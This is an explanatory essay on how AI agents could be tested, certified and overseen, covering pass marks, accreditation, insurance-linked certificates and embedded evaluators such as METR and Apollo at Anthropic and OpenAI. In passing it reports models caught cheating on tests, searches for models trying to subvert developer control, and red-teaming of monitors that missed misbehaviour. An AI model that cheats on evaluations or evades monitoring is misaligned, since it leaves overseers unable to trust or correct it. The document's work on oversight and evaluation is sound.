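The two comments are also more useful together. Suppose the airline sends 1,000 refund requests twice, changing only the passenger's name, and the agent decides 40 of the pairs differently. This could be discrimination, but it could also be inconsistency, since the agent might give different answers in 35 of 1,000 pairs even when the name stays the same. The airline needs Princeton's repeated runs to measure that inconsistency. It should also check whether the differences mostly go against one group, because chance would be a poor explanation if 32 of the 40 did.

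NFHA reports a problem from its own trial that affects any standard test. The developer of the model that acts as judge may retire it, and the test then stops working or its results change meaning. People who read the raw data also found invented facts and faulty prompts that the automatic scoring had missed. A standard that names a particular judge model could be out of date within a year, so it would be better to specify how accurate the judge must be on cases that people have graded.

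### International work

The government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science finished their first joint guide in July 2026, when they met in Seoul. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members also discussed the difficulties they had evaluating agents. The guide builds on AI 800-2, showing that a national draft can shape international guidance. NIST had already said that the network's preliminary consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work.

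The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote the guide for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests. The guide doesn't cover red-teaming, propensity tests or the interpretation of results. It also leaves out agent evaluations, because these raise further questions about reliability, scaffolds and sandboxes. For those, it refers readers to the work of Rabanser and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues, among others, and to AI 800-2, the draft that Princeton criticised for not covering reliability enough. The Princeton metrics therefore appear in the guide only as further reading.

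Parts of the guide would still be useful in a standard for agents. Testers should grade outputs by the same criteria, but they may sometimes vary the prompts, because a prompt that suits one model can make another look less capable than it is. They should check automatic grades against human judgement on a representative sample. The network also warns that automation tends to lead testers to measure what a machine can score easily. For the airline, that would mean counting closed requests instead of checking whether passengers got what the fare rules promise.

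ISO and IEC's joint AI committee had 44 published standards and 48 under development in July, according to Portail Qualité. They include a published standard on AI terminology and a series in development on testing, ISO/IEC 42119. Another project covers performance measurement for classification, regression, clustering and recommendation. In these tasks a system gives one answer at a time, so the project would not cover the order of an agent's actions. A project on the data to include in incident reports could help more, if companies agreed to record exposure along with each incident. Portail Qualité names only 13 of the 48 projects, and none of those is specifically about agents.

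Industry groups may adopt agent metrics before formal standards bodies such as ISO do. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities known for its tests of computing speed, announced in 2025 that it was developing a standard for evaluating agent reliability. A consortium can move faster than ISO because it doesn't need the agreement of national bodies. But MLCommons' members include companies that sell agents, and those companies have an interest in tests that their products pass.

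### Should a standard set a pass mark?

A fixed test with a pass mark would help the people who know least about testing. A small airline without a statistician could buy an agent that had passed, and an insurer could compare two applicants on the same test. It would also prevent a vendor from measuring a 4% error rate and then setting its own limit at 5%.

But the pass mark would soon be outdated. The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its first harmonised standard took effect more than two years later. Over a similar period, accuracy on τ-bench's airline tasks rose from 20.5% for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, to about 80% for the newest models that the Princeton researchers tested. A pass mark of 60% would have seemed demanding at the start and would exclude few new models now. Developers can also game a fixed test. The advocacy groups warned NIST that developers often optimise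 their models for whatever an official evaluation measures. A vendor can also test 20 versions of an agent and choose the one that happened to score highest.

It is also unclear whether anyone knows yet what to put in the test. NIST's open research questions include how to distinguish worst-case performance from average reliability, and how well tests before deployment predict what happens afterwards. Setting a pass mark for "reliable agents" would mean assuming answers to both.

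A process standard avoids these problems because it contains no numbers that can go out of date. A rule such as "set the limit before the test" will be good advice for any model. But a company can follow every step and still have a bad agent, much as the RAF's Nimrod aircraft had a safety case that missed the key dangers. If the records are public, outsiders can see whether the company set itself a lenient limit, but the European drafts don't give the public a right to see a provider's test results.

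There are several ways to get some of the comparability without freezing the test.

A standard can fix how to write, run and grade the tasks while the tester replaces the tasks every year and keeps them secret. Because a new set may be easier or harder than the last, the tester also needs to run last year's agent on the new tasks. Suppose last year's agent handled 95% of the old tasks correctly but handles only 90% of the new ones, while this year's agent handles 93% of the new ones. The new set is harder, and the agent has improved by three points even though its yearly score fell from 95% to 93%. This comparison works only while last year's agent is still available, so the standard would have to require vendors to keep old versions for a time.

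AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark for chatbots, keeps part of its question set secret and bases most of its grades on how a model's rate of unsafe answers compares with that of reference models. The standard for a "good" grade can therefore rise as models improve. But the grade can mislead if the reference models perform poorly, because a model could earn it without being safe.

A standards body can publish test results without setting a pass mark, as NIST has done for face recognition for more than two decades. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs they have never seen and publishes the error rates. Buyers choose the limit that suits them, since a wrong match matters more at a border than in a photo album. In 2019 NIST used these tests to show that many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for some demographic groups as for others,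 a difference that a single pass mark for overall accuracy could have hidden.

The AI Technology Evaluation follows the same pattern, but agents are harder to test this way. A face recognition program only has to compare images and return a number, while testing an agent may require, for example, a working simulation of a booking system, including customers who reply, which somebody has to build and maintain. Many leading models also run only on their developers' computers, so secret tasks would have to pass through those computers unless the developer agreed to other arrangements. Publishing an error rate also protects only the buyers who know how to use it.

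Car safety combines legal minimums with public ratings. In the United States, new cars must meet minimum requirements in crash tests. In the late 1970s the road safety agency also began crashing cars at a higher speed than those requirements then demanded and publishing the results, which it now presents as star ratings. The minimum keeps out the worst cars, and the ratings give manufacturers a reason to exceed it. Europe's rating programme, Euro NCAP, makes its tests harder every few years and dates its ratings, so buyers can tell that a car rated five stars in 2010 faced easier tests than one rated five stars today.

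Crash tests also show how manufacturers respond to a known test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, began to test crashes that hit only the front corner on the driver's side. Carmakers improved their designs and the ratings rose. In 2016 the institute tried the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings for the driver's side. Only one did well enough for a good rating. The carmakers had made real improvements, but mostly on the side that was tested. The institute then added a passenger-side test.

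A car leaves the factory with the same structure that testers crashed, but the airline can give a tested agent a new model, new instructions and a higher payment limit in one afternoon. A star rating for an agent would therefore need an expiry date, and the airline would lose the rating after any change that affected the test result.

Standards bodies could agree on the vocabulary and method for all agents and leave the pass marks to regulators or industry groups that know how much harm an error does in their sector. An error rate that is harmless in one business can ruin another. At 0.25%, the airline's agent would make 500 serious wrong refunds a year before any check, and a bank's agent with 20 million payments would make 50,000 wrong ones. Civil aviation, for example, already has its own limit.

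These limits would do the most good where the harm falls on someone other than the company. The airline hardly needs a standard to make it limit its own losses from wrong refunds, but it has less reason to prevent wrongful refusals, which save it money. An aviation authority could set a limit there, for example that an agent may wrongly refuse at most 1% of valid claims in any language the airline serves. To show this with 95% confidence, the airline would need to test about 300 valid claims in each language with no wrongful refusals, or more if there were any. For ten languages, that is about 3,000 test requests, which the agent could handle in less than a day at its usual pace.

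## Who should run the tests and vouch for the results?

If the airline tests its own agent on valid claims in ten languages, it saves money whenever it overlooks a wrongful refusal. It may still be best placed to run the test, because it has the fare rules, the old requests and staff who can recognise a valid claim. An outside tester has less reason to overlook refusals but must ask the airline for nearly everything it needs.

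| Who tests | Access | Independence | Competence | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Full | None | Knows the system best | Decides for itself |
| A government institute | Public models, and others by agreement | No fees from developers, but has political aims | Strong on security | Free for public models, by agreement for others |
| An independent evaluator | Whatever the developer grants | Depends on who pays and who can end the access | High, but in few organisations | Depends on the contract |
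| A certifier or insurer | Whatever the client supplies | The client usually pays | Strong on procedures, newer to agents | Usually publishes a certificate without the results |

Government institutes have interests of their own. When the US government renamed its institute CAISI in 2025, it also gave it the job of representing US interests abroad, and CAISI now compares Chinese models with American ones. This is a reason to want its methods published, though it doesn't make its results wrong. The institutes also concentrate on national security, so none of them is likely to test an AI agent that handles refunds.

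### What developers disclose

For many agents, outsiders can't see any safety results. The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of public information about 30 prominent agents, found no internal safety test results for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. Of the 13 most autonomous agents, only four had published safety tests of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

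All four come from companies that also develop the underlying models. A vendor that builds an agent on someone else's model can point to the model developer's tests, but those cover a different scaffold and different tools. The counts cover 2025 and may understate what developers publish now. They also don't show that the other companies did no testing. A company may keep its results private because they would help attackers or because they are bad, and a buyer can't tell which. The airline could ask to see them under a confidentiality agreement before it signs a contract.

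### METR's staff inside Anthropic

METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, has worked under very different terms within one year. In June 2026 it published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text (METR, 2026). METR still reported that it had caught this model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

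Anthropic had even more control over METR's review of the misalignment section of its August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, and that it made no redactions. That is reassuring about this review, but when companies can veto reviews, readers can't know whether others were blocked.

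In October, Anthropic announced new terms that give six METR employees what it calls "employee-like" access to its internal AI tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and a workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and mentions early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face.

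METR's first assessment from inside Anthropic appeared in November. It took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staff numbers. It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

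Under the new terms, METR could state its main conclusions but had to withhold much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to reveal that the redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

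Readers therefore have to trust METR where they previously had to trust Anthropic. This is an improvement, because METR has publicly rejected Anthropic's reasoning before. But METR also says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second outside opinion would be most useful for evidence like that.

Redactions don't always weaken a report this much. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. Except where the report notes otherwise, nothing the companies withheld from publication was important to METR's conclusions.

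Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank supervisor has legal powers, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with close personal ties to a client would have to stand aside.

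METR's published criticism suggests that these ties haven't silenced it. The tested companies don't pay METR either, at least for this work, and it reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can tell the public that a risk is too high but can't delay a release.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

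Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can examine OpenAI's alignment tests, many transcripts and a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

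Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developer's control. According to Apollo's statement in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

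| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, tests and records | Set by the agreed scope |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Certain sensitive information | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Confidential information, and employees' statements that it won't confirm |
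| What the assessor can reveal | That redactions occurred and whether they mattered | The same, and which requests for access OpenAI declined | How redactions affected its conclusions, and which statements OpenAI wouldn't confirm |

The ban on results about internal-only models is the most serious of these limits. An agent can do damage inside a company long before release, and outsiders have no other way to learn about it. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over OpenAI, but the public won't see them.

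The rule on employees' statements is easier to defend, because an engineer may be wrong or may describe a system that has since changed. Apollo can publish what an employee says if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. OpenAI could use the rule to keep an embarrassing remark out, but Apollo is then allowed to report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

Goodfire, which develops tools for examining the inside of models, has a different role because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned down the offer. A company that its client might buy has a reason to please the client, though the refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. OpenAI's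 protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI hasn't kept that promise. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

### What the assessors want to examine

METR wants access to the training process as well as the finished model. In its alignment assessment at OpenAI, it will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, METR can test versions of the model saved during training, read records of the model's practice and test runs, and compare those records with what OpenAI's monitors flagged. METR sets its own priorities within that scope. OpenAI has also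 provisionally agreed to the kind of assessment of its monitors that METR proposed in October.

Access to both the runs and the monitoring records lets an assessor estimate what the monitors miss. Suppose a monitor flags 40 runs with misbehaviour, METR's search finds 60, and 30 are in both sets. The monitor caught half of the runs that METR found. If it caught half of all such runs, there are about 80 in total, ten more than the 70 that the two searches found between them. If both searches overlook the same subtle cases, the true total is higher. An outsider with access only to the finished model couldn't make even this rough estimate.

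There is evidence that outsiders find weaknesses the developer has missed. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in early 2026, and another did the same at OpenAI later that year with someone from Redwood Research. METR reports that both exercises uncovered several new vulnerabilities.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the behaviour arose earlier in development. Apollo wants to work as an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning seems sound. This reasoning applies to companies that train models. The airline uses a released model with its own tools and permissions, so it would learn more from a test of that set-up than from a report about OpenAI's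 training.

Access won't help much if nobody knows what to check. Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", because companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a partial answer by building the assessment around specific safety claims by the developer. One of the four claims Apollo will assess at OpenAI is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single clear counterexample would disprove this claim, but a search that finds none gives only an upper limit on how often models make attempts that the assessors would recognise.

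Outside access also creates a security risk, which is one reason companies limit it. Attackers stole one of METR's access keys in 2026 and later probed its public systems. The key was for public models, and METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

### What accreditation shows

In older industries, a buyer who doesn't know a laboratory can check whether it is accredited. Accreditation means that a recognised body has examined the laboratory or certifier and found it competent for a defined kind of work. Three international standards could apply to agents:

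| Standard | Applies to | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories | Impartiality, competent staff, suitable methods, estimates of uncertainty, and checks such as comparisons with other laboratories |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers of products, processes and services | No consultancy on the products they certify, and a final decision by someone who did not do the evaluation |
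| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that audit AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001 | Auditors who understand AI, and enough time for the audit |

A laboratory accredited to ISO/IEC 17025 that tested the refund agent would have to take several steps that AI companies often skip, such as stating the uncertainty of its result. It would also have to validate any method it invented, to the extent the intended use requires. For a published standard method, it would mainly have to show that it can carry out the method properly.

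Accredited laboratories can measure the wrong thing precisely. Suppose the standard method for testing refund agents checks only whether the database shows the right payment. Five laboratories test the same agent and all measure an error rate between 0.19% and 0.21%. Their agreement shows that the test is reproducible, but the agent may never have checked anyone's identity, and all five would have missed it.

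ISO/IEC 17065 has the same limit, since the certifier judges the product against requirements that somebody else may have written badly. ISO/IEC 42006 is even less directly concerned with the agent's behaviour, because the auditor assesses how the company manages AI. Someone has to compare a metric's results with what happens in use to find out whether the metric is valid, and accreditation doesn't provide that comparison.

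### AIUC-1 and insurance

AIUC-1 is a private standard and certificate for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up that also arranges insurance for such agents. It covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. According to the company, an outside auditor reviews the applicant's safeguards, and testers try to make the agent do things such as leak data, invent facts or misuse its tools. The tests take place at least every three months, the certificate lasts a year, and the applicant pays.

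The certificate shows that the applicant met the standard's requirements but gives no failure rate, so the airline couldn't use it to calculate losses. Quarterly testing is more frequent than most audits but infrequent for an agent. The airline changed its agent 12 times in a three-month pilot, and a quarterly test would have covered only one of those versions.

The company says the results help insurers decide what to cover and at what price. It argues for linking certification and insurance because insurers lose money when they trust a bad agent, so they have a reason to demand honest tests. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, announced insurance that relied on its AIUC-1 certification.

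That is a better incentive than most certifiers have, but only the company that pays the claims has it. A firm that writes the standard and arranges the insurance earns money when it sells them, and it may lose little if another insurer bears the losses. The incentive is also limited to losses the policy covers. An insurer that covers payments to fraudsters would care about the airline's identity checks, but not about passengers whose valid claims the agent refused. There is no good evidence that the certificate predicts losses, and there won't be until insurers publish claims records for certified and uncertified agents.

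### When the tested party pays

Credit ratings offer unusually clear evidence that who pays for an assessment can affect its result. Moody's began charging bond issuers for its ratings around 1970, while S&P kept charging investors until 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid for them, but rose to the same level once S&P also charged issuers. This suggests that the change in who paid made S&P's ratings more generous, though it doesn't show which agency's ratings were more accurate.

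Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat were less accurate when factories chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements put the figure at 59%. In an experiment by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), some plants instead got a randomly assigned auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central pool and knew that others would repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to wrongly report a plant as compliant, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

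A vendor that can pick the luckiest of 20 versions of an agent can also pick the most favorable report from several honest laboratories. Suppose it sends an agent with a true error rate of 0.4% to five laboratories that each run 1,000 tests. There is about a 38% chance that at least one laboratory finds no more than one error, and the vendor can publish only that report. A public register that lists each test before it starts would expose this selective reporting at little expense. Vendors would dislike the register because it would also reveal the tests they failed.

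Assigning testers at random, as in Gujarat, addresses the conflict more directly, but it needs an organisation to collect the fees and check the work, and enough competent testers to choose from. Few organisations can yet assess the most capable agents. The US Congress considered a similar system for complex securities in 2010 and had the financial regulator, the SEC, study it, but it was never adopted by the SEC. Evaluators can avoid the conflict by refusing fees, as METR and Transluce have done in these pilots, but then the amount of testing depends on donors.

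The airline doesn't need any of this for losses it bears itself. For wrongful refusals, an aviation authority could charge every airline a fee, choose the laboratory and have a second one repeat a tenth of the tests. If a person takes five minutes to judge each of the 3,000 claims, the test takes 250 hours and the repeats add 25. The simulated booking system would probably cost more, and the laboratory might have to get it from the airline. The laboratory would then have to compare the simulation with live records, because an airline that controls the simulation can make the test easier even if it pays the laboratory nothing.
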